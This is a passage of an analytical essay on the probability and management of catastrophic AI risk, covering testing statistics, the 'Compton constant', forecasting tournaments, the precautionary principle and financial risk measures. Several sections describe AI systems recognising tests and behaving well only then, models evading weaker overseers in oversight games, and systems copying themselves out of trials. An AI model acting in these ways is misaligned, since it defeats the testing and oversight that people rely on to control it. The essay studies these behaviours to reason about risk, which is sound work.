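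Littlewood and Strigini also calculate that, for someone with no prior opinion of a program that has run for *t* hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another *s* hours without failing is *t*/(*t* + *s*). After 1,000 hours without failure, the program has a 50% chance of lasting another 1,000, but only a 10% chance of lasting another 9,000. Anyone who wants much more confidence needs another basis for it, such as trust in the developer's methods.

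That trust also needs evidence. If a method has succeeded *n* times out of *n*, the same kind of calculation puts the chance of success next time at (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). For a company that had released ten models without a catastrophe, this would be 11/12, leaving about an 8% chance that the next release causes one. The 8% reflects how little anyone can learn from ten cases and doesn't measure how dangerous the next model is.

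Engineers still have not solved this problem. The international safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing for the most critical software, but *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out that the standard also states such tests can hardly ever demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

### When the tests do not match the use

The rule of three assumes that *p* is the same in every test and in real use. If a company retrains its model after two million clean trials, its count, strictly speaking, goes back to zero, because the trials were of a system it no longer uses. Littlewood and Strigini warn that even a repair can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much worse a bad repair can make a program. AI developers make much bigger changes than repairs, since they replace their models every few months and often give them new tools in between.

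The tests also have to resemble real use. Summer Yue's email agent passed its trial on a small mailbox and failed on a large one, and running the small trial a million times would not have revealed the problem.

A failure rate calculated from tests is misleading if the system can recognise a test. For example, a model might behave perfectly whenever it detects a test but misbehave in 1% of real tasks. Three million tests without a failure would appear to show a failure rate below one in a million, when the true rate in use would be 10,000 times higher. Further tests would make the wrong figure look more precise. A risk manager therefore cannot interpret the test results without knowing whether the model can tell a test from real use, and only technical research can establish that.

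### Calculating from a model

People can sometimes model the causes of an event they have never seen and so estimate its probability. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a large asteroid hitting the Earth. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and know how frequency falls as size increases, so they can work out roughly how often large impacts occur. Data from nuclear weapons tests helps them calculate how large an asteroid would have to be to darken the skies and ruin the world's agriculture. Similarly, engineers can use measured failure rates for pumps and valves in their fault trees for nuclear plants.

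No such measurements exist for an AI catastrophe. Suppose an analyst divides the catastrophe into five steps: a company builds a highly capable system, the system has harmful goals, the company's tests miss them, the system gets control of something important, and people fail to stop it. The analyst estimates the probability of each step, assuming the earlier ones have happened, and multiplies the five estimates. If each estimate is 50%, the result is about 3%. If each is 80%, the result is about 33%, and if each is 20%, it is about 0.03%. Analysts who agree on how the catastrophe would happen could therefore give answers that differ by a factor of about 1,000.

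This is still useful, because it shows people which step they disagree about. But the analyst is now guessing the inputs instead of the answer. The result also covers only the route the analyst thought of, and any other route would add to the risk.

In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates treats the inputs to the estimate as uncertain by orders of magnitude. The essay's best estimate of the probability of a catastrophe from out-of-control artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks) is about 1.6%. Bates warns that averages are misleading here and prefers to say that the risk is more likely than not below 3%.

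A simplified example shows why the average can mislead. Suppose that a catastrophe requires three steps, and that the probability of each step is equally likely to be 90% or 1%. This gives eight equally likely combinations. If all three probabilities are 90%, the risk of catastrophe is 73%. In the other seven combinations, it is below 1%. The average across all eight is about 9%. Using the same model and inputs, one person could truthfully report a 9% risk and another could truthfully report that the risk is probably under 1%. Someone who hears only the second report might relax, although it leaves out the combination that accounts for nearly all of the risk.

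### The Compton constant

Before the first atomic bomb test, in July 1945, some physicists wondered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. According to a story that may not be true, Arthur Compton and his colleagues put the probability below three in 100,000, and Compton therefore supported going ahead. PC Gamer quotes Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, as saying that companies building superintelligence also need to calculate a probability, "the Compton constant", that people will lose control of it, and that saying they feel good about it isn't enough. Tegmark hopes that if several companies agreed on a method and published their results, this would create political pressure for safety measures.

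Engels, Baek and two colleagues at MIT, including Tegmark, proposed a way to start estimating this probability in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025). They had language models play simple games in which one model tries to evade oversight and a typically weaker model tries to stop it, and measured how the results changed with the two models' abilities. If researchers did the same in much more realistic settings, the rate at which the stronger model won would serve as an estimate of the Compton constant.

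The estimate would apply to one attempt at keeping control. If a company has to succeed repeatedly, at intervals of length τ, and one failure is permanent, the probability of still being in control after time *t* is:

*P*(*t*) = (1 − *p*)^(*t*/τ)

Here *p* is the Compton constant. Engels and colleagues define the "control half life" as the time at which the probability of having kept control falls to one half. If *p* is 1% and the company faces one such challenge a month, the half-life is 69 months, or a little under six years. Cutting *p* to 0.1% extends it to about 58 years, and so does leaving *p* at 1% but facing a challenge only once every ten months. Companies could therefore reduce the danger by taking on these challenges less often, even if each one was no safer.

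The formula has the same structure as the one for clean trials and also assumes that *p* stays constant and the attempts are independent. A system that learned from a failed escape would break both assumptions. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that real stages of oversight may depend on one another, which could make errors either larger or smaller. They also acknowledge that their games are simplified and that they told the models to misbehave. A model following such instructions may not act like one that developed harmful goals in training. The method also requires extending a trend measured on existing models to systems far more capable than any of them.

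Compton's physicists could work from laws of nature, which do not change depending on who is watching, but Tegmark's proposal has no equivalent foundation yet. The proposal would still force companies to publish their assumptions, so that outsiders could criticise them. However, several companies using the same method could reach the same wrong estimate.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

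The most elaborate attempt to get a probability from human judgement was the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were either specialists in AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and other threats, or "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions up to about two years ahead. They made forecasts, wrote down their reasons and spent months trying to persuade one another, with prize money for doing this well.

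The organisers couldn't wait until 2100 to score forecasts of extinction, and anyone who correctly predicted it wouldn't be alive to receive a prize. They therefore used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting other participants' forecasts. This works if careful thought brings everyone closer to the truth, but if there is little evidence to think about, it may only reward people for guessing what others believe.

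According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023), the median AI expert gave a 3% probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. The experts also disagreed widely among themselves, with a quarter giving 0.25% or less and another quarter giving 12% or more. For extinction from any cause, the median expert gave 6% and the median superforecaster 1%.

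Months of argument did little to bring the groups closer to agreement. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, note that this would be puzzling if the participants had been methodically weighing the evidence, but less so if they were looking for support for what they already believed, with little risk that events would soon embarrass them. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years, and they overestimated how worried everyone else was.

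The makeup of the groups also affected the results. Readers discussing the announcement pointed out that about 42% of the experts, but only 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement. Many members of that movement see AI as one of the greatest threats to humanity. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters, and those who stayed may have been unusually interested in extinction.

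The wording of the question can matter even more. In the organisers' separate survey of the public, people who answered in odds, such as "1 in 10,000", put the risk of extinction about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. One of the institute's employees expected a smaller effect among the tournament's participants, who had more experience with probabilities or had already thought about the subject. Even a small fraction of that effect would be larger than the gap between the experts and the superforecasters.

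### Checking the tournament against events

By 2025, the institute knew the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Both groups had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more than the experts. In July 2025, AI systems performed at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3% probability and the experts 8.6%. Across four measures of AI progress, the superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7% and the experts 24.6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025).

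The data does not show that the experts are also more likely to be right about extinction. On all the short-term questions together, which also covered subjects such as climate technology and nuclear weapons, the two groups were almost equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups did no better than a simple rule that assumed nothing would change. The most accurate participants were neither more nor less worried about extinction than the least accurate.

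The result weakens one argument for the lower figure. In 2024 Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that if people trusted any of these numbers, they should prefer those of the forecasting experts, because research had shown that forecasting experts usually outperform specialists. But the specialists did better at predicting AI progress. Someone who foresaw the rapid progress could still be wrong, however, about whether a very capable system would escape control or whether people could stop it.

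### Current estimates

In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science team, publicly agreed that AI could kill all humans. In Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), he puts the probability at ">10% within the next decade" and says that Anthropic does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. He is concerned about future systems; Outlook India's *AI Could 'Kill All Humans'?* reports that he considers the risk from existing models "low". According to Fortune (2026), Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, wrote that more senior employees tend to be more worried.

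The *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026) from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, reports contributors' estimates of a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. These estimates concern how soon very capable AI will arrive, but people often quote such figures alongside estimates of the chance of extinction as though they measured the same thing.

| Forecaster | Event | Period | Estimate |
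|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 (median) | AI causes human extinction | By 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts, 2022 (median) | AI causes human extinction | By 2100 | 3% |
| Evan Hubinger, 2026 | AI kills all humans | Within ten years | Above 10% |
| Dario Amodei, 2023, as cited by Engels and colleagues | Powerful AI escapes human control | None given | 10–20% |
| Max Tegmark, 2025 | Highly advanced AI threatens humanity | None given | 90% |
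| AI Futures Project, 2026 | AI beats top experts at virtually all tasks | Before 2028 | 35–65% |

The estimates differ partly because they cover different events. People could lose control of a system without dying out, and Tegmark's figure assumes that somebody builds highly advanced AI, while Hubinger's allows for the chance that nobody does within ten years. But the first three rows are close enough to compare. Hubinger's minimum for one decade is more than three times the AI experts' median for most of a century. Four years of rapid AI progress separate the two, so new evidence may explain part of the gap. Differences in temperament or colleagues might explain it just as well, and nobody can tell which from the numbers alone.

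People also interpret the same figure very differently. Narayanan and Kapoor recall that Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, offered a 15% estimate as a sign of optimism about technology. They thought an optimist's figure should be about a thousand times lower.

### Why a good forecasting record does not settle it

A forecaster who cannot explain an estimate might still earn trust by having been right before. Forecasting contests use scoring rules to measure accuracy. One of the most common is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better.

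Scores of this kind barely change when a forecaster greatly exaggerates the risk of a very rare event. Suppose an event has a true probability of 0.01%, and a forecaster says 1%, which is 100 times too high. On average, this raises the forecaster's score by (0.01 − 0.0001)², or about 0.0001. Saying 60% for the toss of a fair coin raises it by (0.6 − 0.5)², or 0.01. The small error about the coin therefore worsens the score about 100 times as much as the huge exaggeration of a remote danger.

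Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event. One always reports it, while the other reports 1% whenever the true probability is lower than that. They calculate that it would take about a trillion forecasts to identify the better forecaster with 95% confidence using the Brier score, and about 100 million using the logarithmic score, another common measure. The logarithmic score also gives an infinite penalty to anyone who says 0% for something that then happens, so a cautious forecaster may prefer to guess high.

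The same limits apply to AI forecasters. In September 2026, AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and machines (AFP, *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*, 2026). In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026), Ben Wilson reports a statistical tie between the ten best AI forecasters and ten human professionals. These results are impressive, but they are for questions that are answered within months. A system can do well on such questions by combining recent news with the record of similar events, and no such record exists for extinction. An AI system asked about the danger of AI would also have learned from the published opinions of the people who already disagree about it.

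### Should governments use these numbers?

Narayanan and Kapoor object to governments relying on such forecasts, though not to people making them or companies using them privately. They argue that a government that restricts what people may do owes them a justification that reasonable people can accept, and that "an expert's intuition is 10%" does not meet that standard. They also worry about multiplying a guessed probability by the size of a catastrophe. If billions of lives are at stake, even a 1% risk seems to justify almost any measure, including a halt to AI development, so the decision depends on a figure that nobody can defend. They want governments to choose policies that do some good even if the risk is negligible, and to reject restrictions on AI development.

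A reader of the essay replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how Narayanan and Kapoor can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary and would probably make things worse. The reader suggested that policies should also do some good if the risk turns out to be high. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that the burden of proof lies with whoever wants to limit other people's freedom. That is a political principle, and someone could reject it while accepting everything they say about forecasting.

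Another reader pointed out that it is unclear what the estimates assume about human effort. Astronomers can give the odds of an asteroid striking the Earth if nobody tries to deflect it. AI has no obvious equivalent, because companies try to make their systems controllable as part of making them useful. A forecaster who says 5% may be expecting governments to take strong precautions. If officials read the figure as reassurance and drop the precautions, the estimate no longer applies.

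The philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi takes a more sweeping sceptical view. She argues that nobody can say what a machine would have to do to build machines smarter than people, since anyone who knew would already have done it, and that the prospect is therefore purely speculative and gives no rational basis for concern. Häggström (2026), in *Against radical skepticism about future technologies*, replies that this argument would apply equally to every technology that does not yet exist. By her standard, economists could not forecast growth, because it depends largely on future inventions. In 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine", and the next day Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Hattiangadi's argument would imply that Rutherford was right to dismiss the idea, and that the letter Szilard and Albert Einstein sent to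 President Roosevelt in 1939 about nuclear weapons had no rational basis.

Häggström's reply succeeds against Hattiangadi but only partly answers Narayanan and Kapoor, whom he does not discuss. They accept that it can make sense to assign a probability to an event that has never happened, but object that the existing figures for AI lack support. They allow that better evidence could change this. The nuclear weapons example slightly supports their position, since Szilard could point to a physical mechanism and did not need to survey physicists for probability estimates.

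Häggström's argument is stronger against their advice to reject restrictions on AI development. He points out that people cannot rely on trial and error, as they have with most inventions, if a failure might leave nobody to learn from it. If governments had to wait for a well-supported probability before restricting anything, they could never act in time against a danger that can occur only once.

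## How should people decide when the odds are unknown and the loss is final?

Ordinary cost-benefit analysis compares options by their expected value. It works well when people make many similar decisions, because gains on some make up for losses on others. A car insurer that loses money on one driver can make it back on the next thousand. The method is harder to apply to out-of-control AI, because nobody can supply well-founded probabilities and no later gains could make up for a permanent loss.

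### Ruin and repetition

Suppose a gambler repeatedly stakes everything on a coin toss, where heads triples the money and tails loses it all. Each toss multiplies the average fortune by 1.5, so the expected value favours playing. After ten tosses the average fortune is about 58 times the starting sum, but only one gambler in 1,024 still has any money, and that gambler's winnings account for the whole average. Anyone who keeps playing will almost certainly end up with nothing.

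The same thing happens more slowly when the risk is small. If an activity has a probability *p* of causing ruin each time, the chance of surviving *n* rounds is the same as for a clean run of tests, so the chance of ruin at some point is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If a decision carries a 1% risk of ruin, the chance of ruin rises to about 39% after 50 repetitions, 63% after 100, and 95% after 300. Each decision may look reasonable because its risk is only 1%, but the same reasoning would justify the next one too. In *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) conclude that people should treat any genuine risk of total ruin as if the ruin were inevitable.

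That conclusion assumes the risk does not shrink quickly. If developers started with a 1% risk and halved it with each new model, the total risk would stay below 2% however many models they built. It is uncertain whether the risk from AI could fall this way, because developers learn from each model but also make the next one more capable.

### How much to stake

Professional gamblers and investors avoid ruin mainly by limiting the size of each bet. In 1956 John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, worked out what share of a fortune to stake to make it grow fastest in the long run. For a bet that pays even money and wins with probability *p*, the Kelly criterion gives a stake of 2*p* − 1 of the fortune. A gambler with a 60% chance of winning should stake 20% each time.

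If this gambler wins 60 bets out of 100, the fortune grows to about 7.5 times its starting size. Someone who stakes 40% each time has a higher expected value on every bet, but after the same 60 wins and 40 losses has about 22% less than at the start. The larger stake does better on average only because a few very lucky gamblers win enormous amounts.

The formula works only if the odds are right. If the true chance of winning is 55%, the correct stake is 10%, and gamblers who stake 20% of their money each time gain almost nothing over time. Many investors therefore stake half the formula's amount or less.

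AI developers can do something similar by releasing a system to a few users first, or by giving it few permissions. This limits the loss as long as the harm stays where it starts. But if a system could copy itself out of the trial and spread, even a small trial would put everyone at risk. Under the Kelly criterion, a bettor never stakes everything on a bet that might lose, so if the only possible stake is everything, the bettor should decline the bet.

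### The precautionary principle

The precautionary principle holds that people should sometimes act against a suspected danger before scientists have confirmed it. Under the mild version in the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. Taleb and his co-authors propose a stricter rule for the much narrower set of actions that might ruin society as a whole. Anyone proposing such an action would have to show with near certainty that it is safe, and even very large benefits would not count in its favour.

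The rule applies only if the harm could spread through the whole system and nobody could reverse it. They wouldn't apply it to small amounts of nuclear power, because an accident damages one region and experts have studied the risks extensively. They would apply it to genetically modified crops, because the crops can crossbreed with wild plants and spread beyond anyone's control.

Taleb and colleagues separate this principle from risk management, which they reserve for losses that have a limit. Where ruin is possible, they accept only one strategy, which is to change the plan so that ruin is no longer possible. This complicates Aaron Brown's case for bringing financial risk managers into AI. Brown borrowed Taleb's criticism of estimated probabilities, but Taleb's reasoning implies that the usual risk-management methods are unsuitable for the worst dangers.

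By this standard, risk management applies to an email agent that deletes an inbox, while the precautionary principle applies to a system that could spread across the internet and resist removal. But developers may not know which kind of system they have until they have built and tested it, and by then they have already taken some of the risk.

Taleb and his co-authors also argue that, under the principle, distrust of disaster forecasts is a reason to give the danger more attention, although people who distrust them often give it less. They reason that greater uncertainty widens the range of possible outcomes and so makes the worst ones more likely. Like Perrow, they are wary of added safety devices and would rather remove the source of danger. For AI, this would favour withholding permissions from a system over assigning a second AI system to watch it.

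### The dismal theorem

The Harvard economist Martin Weitzman proved a related result, which he called the "dismal theorem", in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009). Under certain conditions, the expected value of one more guaranteed unit of future consumption is infinite, so standard cost-benefit analysis gives no usable answer.

Worse disasters are usually less likely, but the expected loss can still be infinite if harm grows faster than likelihood falls. Suppose that each step up in severity makes a disaster 100 times less likely and ten times more harmful. The contributions to the expected loss are then 1, 0.1, 0.01 and so on, which add up to about 1.1, so an analyst can safely ignore the most extreme cases. If each step instead makes the disaster ten times less likely and 100 times more harmful, the contributions are 1, 10, 100 and so on.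 The total then grows without limit, and the least likely disasters contribute the most.

Millner (2013), in *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks*, sets out the theorem's conditions, which in plain terms are:

1. An extra unit of consumption becomes more valuable without limit as people approach having nothing.
2. People do not know how widely outcomes can vary, and have only a limited amount of data from which to estimate it.
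3. Nothing they knew beforehand makes extremely wide variation sufficiently unlikely.

The second condition matters because ignorance can create a fat tail. Even when outcomes follow a bell curve, on which extreme events are very rare, nobody may know how wide the curve is. It could be much wider than the data suggests, and an analyst who allows for this has to give extreme events a higher probability.

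Weitzman kept the amount society should spend finite by setting a lower limit on consumption, based on how much society would pay to reduce the risk of its own destruction. In one of his examples, society would give up about 1% of its consumption to remove a one-in-100,000 chance of catastrophe. He calculated that, on that basis, it should give up about 83% to remove a 0.5% chance. If society valued its survival a tenth as much, the same formula would give 33% for the same 0.5% chance.

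In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010), the economist William Nordhaus accepts the theorem's mathematics but considers its conditions too strong. The expected loss is infinite only if the tail is very fat or people are very averse to risk. He gives the example of an asteroid that people could deflect for $10 trillion. If having nothing to consume is infinitely bad, they should pay this sum however small the chance of a collision. Nordhaus also notes that the theorem does not compare policies. If no policy could prevent the very worst outcomes, those outcomes would not affect the choice between policies.

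Millner shows that the theorem extends to choices between policies, so he does not find Nordhaus's second objection decisive. He considers the objection about infinite harm much stronger. Economists can avoid infinite answers by describing people's preferences with a different formula, but someone then has to decide how bad a catastrophe is compared with ordinary losses. Millner considers this both an ethical and an empirical question.

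### What a theory of ruin needs to know

Weitzman listed "runaway computer systems" among half a dozen possible catastrophes his theorem might apply to, although he thought climate change was more worrying. He judged each case by how much people already knew about it. Astronomers know enough about asteroids to put the chance of a very large impact close to zero, but nobody had seen greenhouse gases released so rapidly before.

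Weitzman also considered genetically modified crops and came to nearly the opposite conclusion from Taleb and his co-authors. Natural selection has already tried countless combinations of genes, so he thought it unlikely that crops bred for human purposes would outcompete wild plants. He and Taleb's group both take extreme events seriously. They disagree because they make different assumptions about biology.

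This disagreement bears on who should assess the danger of AI. Taleb and his co-authors complain that risk specialists who question genetically modified crops get asked whether they are biologists, while nobody asks a roulette expert whether he is a carpenter. A roulette expert doesn't need carpentry because the wheel's properties are known and matter only for how they affect the odds. With crops or AI, someone first has to establish whether harm can spread and whether people could stop it, and for AI that is a job for computer scientists.

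### When every option carries some risk

Taleb and his co-authors argue that ruin is an infinite loss because it lasts forever, so any chance of it outweighs any finite benefit. But if two options both carry some chance of ruin, expected value doesn't distinguish a reckless plan from a very safe one, because a one-in-ten chance of an infinite loss has the same expected value as a one-in-a-trillion chance.

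People could instead choose the option with the lowest total probability of ruin. Suppose, with invented figures, that humanity has a 3% chance of being destroyed this century by a pandemic or nuclear war, and that advanced AI would reduce this to 2% by improving medicine and early warning. Developing AI would then lower the total risk to about 2.5% if AI added a 0.5% risk of its own, but raise it to about 7% if AI added 5%. Precaution could therefore mean developing AI or forgoing it, depending on estimates that nobody can yet support. Weitzman raised the same difficulty about climate change, where remedies such as nuclear power and geoengineering have extreme risks of their own.

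Delay can also do harm. If AI would help to cure a disease that kills a million people a year, each year of delay could mean a million more deaths. But humanity can survive such losses and end a delay that turns out to be unnecessary, whereas it cannot reverse extinction. This is a good reason to favour delay when the danger is serious and a pause would help people understand it, but a weak reason for an open-ended halt during which nobody learns anything.

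Taleb and his co-authors face a similar objection about food, because supporters of modified crops say that refusing them could cause famine. They reply that this is like urging people to play Russian roulette to get out of poverty. Their reply depends on there being a safer way to prevent famine, and they suggest that the United States, which turns more than 40% of its corn into fuel, could stop doing so. Anyone who wants to forbid a form of AI as a precaution should likewise be able to say how people would get its main benefits another way, or why they can do without them.

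Critics also say that the principle would forbid everything, since even crossing the road is dangerous. Taleb and his co-authors answer that one pedestrian's death does not cause everyone else's. This distinction exempts everyday risks from the principle, but it helps little with a technology when people disagree about whether the harm could spread.

### A lower bar for larger harms

The philosopher Huw Price argues more modestly, in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), that the worse a possible failure would be, the less likely it must be before people can safely ignore it. Hospital emergency departments already work this way, examining anyone who might be having a heart attack and accepting many false alarms, because missing a heart attack could be fatal. Criminal courts accept the opposite kind of error and let some guilty people go free, because convicting an innocent person is the worse mistake.

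Price was responding to an editorial in the journal *Nature*, which told people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday and concentrate on existing harms. He argued that people who want to dismiss the doomsday warnings need much stronger evidence than people who want to investigate them, because wrongly dismissing them would do much more harm. He did not claim that the warnings were correct.

A precaution that costs *C* and would certainly prevent a loss of *L* is worth taking when the probability of the loss is greater than *C*/*L*. For a loss of $100 trillion, roughly a year of world output, a $1 billion research programme that prevented it would be worthwhile at a probability above one in 100,000, while a delay that cost $1 trillion would need a probability above 1%. Price's argument supports taking the danger seriously, but it does not show that any particular restriction is justified.

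### Policies that work across many futures

Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that do not depend on the probability of catastrophe. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they recommend resilience, which means preparing in advance to limit the damage when something goes wrong. They also want governments to prefer policies that people with very different values can accept.

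"AI as Normal Technology" sorts resilience policies into four groups and says the first three will help however AI develops. The first group protects the foundations of democracy, such as a free press. The second builds knowledge and skills through measures such as funding research on AI risks, requiring developers to disclose information and hiring technical experts into government. The third provides practical defences such as early warning systems, reports of harmful incidents and protection for whistleblowers. The fourth includes encouraging competition and the release of open models, which anyone can download and modify. These policies would help if AI develops like earlier technologies, but could make a superintelligent system harder to control. The paper recommends pursuing these policies cautiously and being ready to change course.

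They oppose "nonproliferation", which means restricting powerful AI to a few organisations, because the defence fails if somebody steals or reproduces a model. Nonproliferation would also increase crowding, since more companies would depend on the same few models. A follow-up essay, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), argues that such restrictions would delay the spread of dangerous capabilities by a few months at most. It also admits that governments have done little to build resilience, partly because doing so requires many agencies to cooperate, whereas a president can restrict a company with a single order.

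There is some agreement on the less controversial measures. Fist and Khan, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, also support preparing for severe risks despite substantial uncertainty. But the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* rejects the assumptions behind Narayanan and Kapoor's broader argument. It predicts that AI will begin to improve itself within two to ten years and become capable of things they think it cannot do.

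The choice also depends on which decision rule people use. In the following example, invented scores show how good or bad each result would be:

| Choice | AI proves easy to control | AI proves hard to control |
|---|---|---|
| Develop at full speed | 100 | −1,000 |
| Develop more slowly and build resilience | 80 | −60 |
| Halt | 0 | 0 |

Someone who thinks there is a 1% chance that AI will be hard to control, and wants the highest expected value, would develop at full speed. Someone who follows maximin, which means choosing the option with the best worst case, would halt. Under a third rule, minimax regret, a person compares each option's result with the best result available in the same future and chooses the option whose largest gap is smallest. The largest gap is 1,000 for full speed, 100 for a halt and 60 for resilience, so someone using this rule would choose resilience.

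Resilience wins under the third rule only because it cuts the loss from 1,000 to 60. If people lost control permanently and could not recover, resilience would also score −1,000, and the same rule would favour a halt. Narayanan and Kapoor's approach is strongest for accidents and misuse that society can survive. For the worst case, it relies on their prediction that people will remain in control.

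### Who should set the limit?

When engineers and regulators cannot eliminate a danger, they often set a tolerable level of risk. Commercial aviation has about 100,000 flights a day and around three serious accidents a year, or about one accident for every ten million flights. Price suggests one in ten million as a very rough upper bound on the acceptable risk from AI that could threaten the human species.

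A risk limit of one in ten million a year means little until someone specifies what it applies to. Over a century, it would allow a total risk of about one in 100,000. If it applied to each new model, and companies released 50 models a year, the total would be 50 times higher. The limit would also have to cover all developers together, since people care about their overall chance of dying, not which company causes it. A crash that kills 200 people is a poor guide to an event that could kill eight billion, or 40 million times as many. And by the rule of three, showing through tests alone that a system met the limit would take about 30 million trials without a failure.

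AI companies are badly placed to choose the limit themselves. Suppose a company worth $500 billion expects to earn $10 billion from a new system, which has a one-in-1,000 chance of causing $100 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $100 billion, ten times the profit. But the company cannot lose more than it is worth, so its own expected loss is only $0.5 billion, and releasing the system looks like a good deal for its shareholders. Most of the risk falls on people who never agreed to it, including people in countries with no AI industry and people not yet born.

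The company's managers may also persuade themselves that the risk is lower than it is. In January 1986 engineers at Thiokol, which made the booster rockets for the space shuttle *Challenger*, warned that rubber seals might fail in cold weather. Their managers at first recommended a delay, but changed their minds under pressure from NASA. The shuttle exploded after launch, killing all seven people on board. According to Price, NASA's management had aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of one in 100,000, while engineers put it at about one in 100. The shuttle programme lost two spacecraft in 135 flights. Setting an official target had not made the shuttle that safe, and the engineers, who were best able to judge the danger, did not have the final say.

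Technical experts may be the best people to estimate the chance of failure, but that does not give them the authority to decide what chance of death other people should accept. Governments have a better claim because they can consult the public and answer to it, although no single government represents everyone at risk. There is also no neutral way to combine people's preferences. Millner shows that in some cases a few extremely cautious people can determine the result for a whole society, so someone has to decide how much weight to give them.

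Some people will reject any numerical limit. Parra-Orlandoni (2026), in *On Danger, Risk, and the Space Between*, distinguishes those who see AI as a risk to measure and reduce from those who see it as a danger that nobody has the right to impose. The second group's objection is moral, not a mistake about probability, so thresholds and safeguards do not answer it, and a better estimate would not necessarily change their minds.

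Risk managers can expose hidden assumptions, check that a limit covers the total risk, and point out when the people who benefit from taking a risk are not the ones who would bear the loss. Computer scientists can find out whether a system is capable of causing a permanent loss, and may be able to make it safer. Neither profession has special authority to decide how much risk of such a loss is worth taking, or for what benefits, because that is a value judgement.

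## What can the methods of finance contribute?

The methods of finance can help a society or a company keep to the level of risk it has decided to accept. To do this, banks measure what they could lose, imagine how they might fail, limit what their traders may do and pay others to take on some of the risk. Banks have used these methods for a long time, and the methods have sometimes failed spectacularly.

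### Value at risk and expected shortfall

A bank that owns thousands of loans and securities wants a single figure for how much it could lose. In the 1990s many banks settled on value at risk (VaR), the loss they will not exceed with a stated probability over a stated period. If a bank's one-day 99% VaR is $50 million, it expects to lose no more than $50 million on 99 days out of 100. Banks usually estimate VaR from how prices have moved in recent years.

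VaR gives no indication of how bad the hundredth day could be. Suppose an investment has a 0.5% chance of losing $1 billion and otherwise loses nothing. There is no loss in 99.5% of cases, so the 99% VaR is zero. Expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst stated share of cases, does register the danger. The worst 2.5% of cases consist of the 0.5% in which the bank loses $1 billion and another 2% in which it loses nothing, so the 97.5% expected shortfall is:

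(0.5 × $1 billion + 2 × $0) / 2.5 = $200 million

A trader with a VaR limit can therefore take an enormous risk without breaching it, as long as the disaster is unlikely enough. VaR can also make spreading risk look dangerous. If two independent loans each have a 0.8% chance of losing $1 billion, each has a 99% VaR of zero. The chance that at least one goes bad is about 1.6%, so the two together have a 99% VaR of $1 billion. The 97.5% expected shortfall makes more sense here, because it is $320 million for each loan and $640 million for the pair, so holding both looks no riskier than the two loans counted separately.

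In August 2007, David Viniar, the chief financial officer of Goldman Sachs, told the *Financial Times* that the bank was seeing "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". If prices followed a bell curve, even one such day would be unlikely in the history of the universe. The risk models were wrong, partly because they relied on data from calm years in which American house prices kept rising. Many of the most dangerous mortgage securities had top credit ratings and prices that barely moved, so the models recorded little risk. The models also assumed that a bank could sell its holdings within days, but in the crisis hardly anyone was buying.

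The Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, responded in 2009 by requiring banks to also calculate VaR using data from a period of severe stress. In 2016 it replaced 99% VaR with 97.5% expected shortfall in its rules for trading risk. On a bell curve the two figures are almost identical, at 2.33 and 2.34 standard deviations, so the change matters mainly when the tail is fat. But expected shortfall needs more data about rare events, which banks lack. In 1,000 days of records, only 25 fall in the worst 2.5%, and one unprecedented day could change their average greatly.

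*An Artificial Intelligence Value at Risk Approach* (2025) applies VaR to AI systems' failures of privacy, fairness, accuracy and robustness. *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (2025) gives formulas for both measures and notes the common criticism that VaR ignores the shape of the tail. These methods suit a company whose chatbot makes thousands of small, similar mistakes, because the company can count them and add up their costs.

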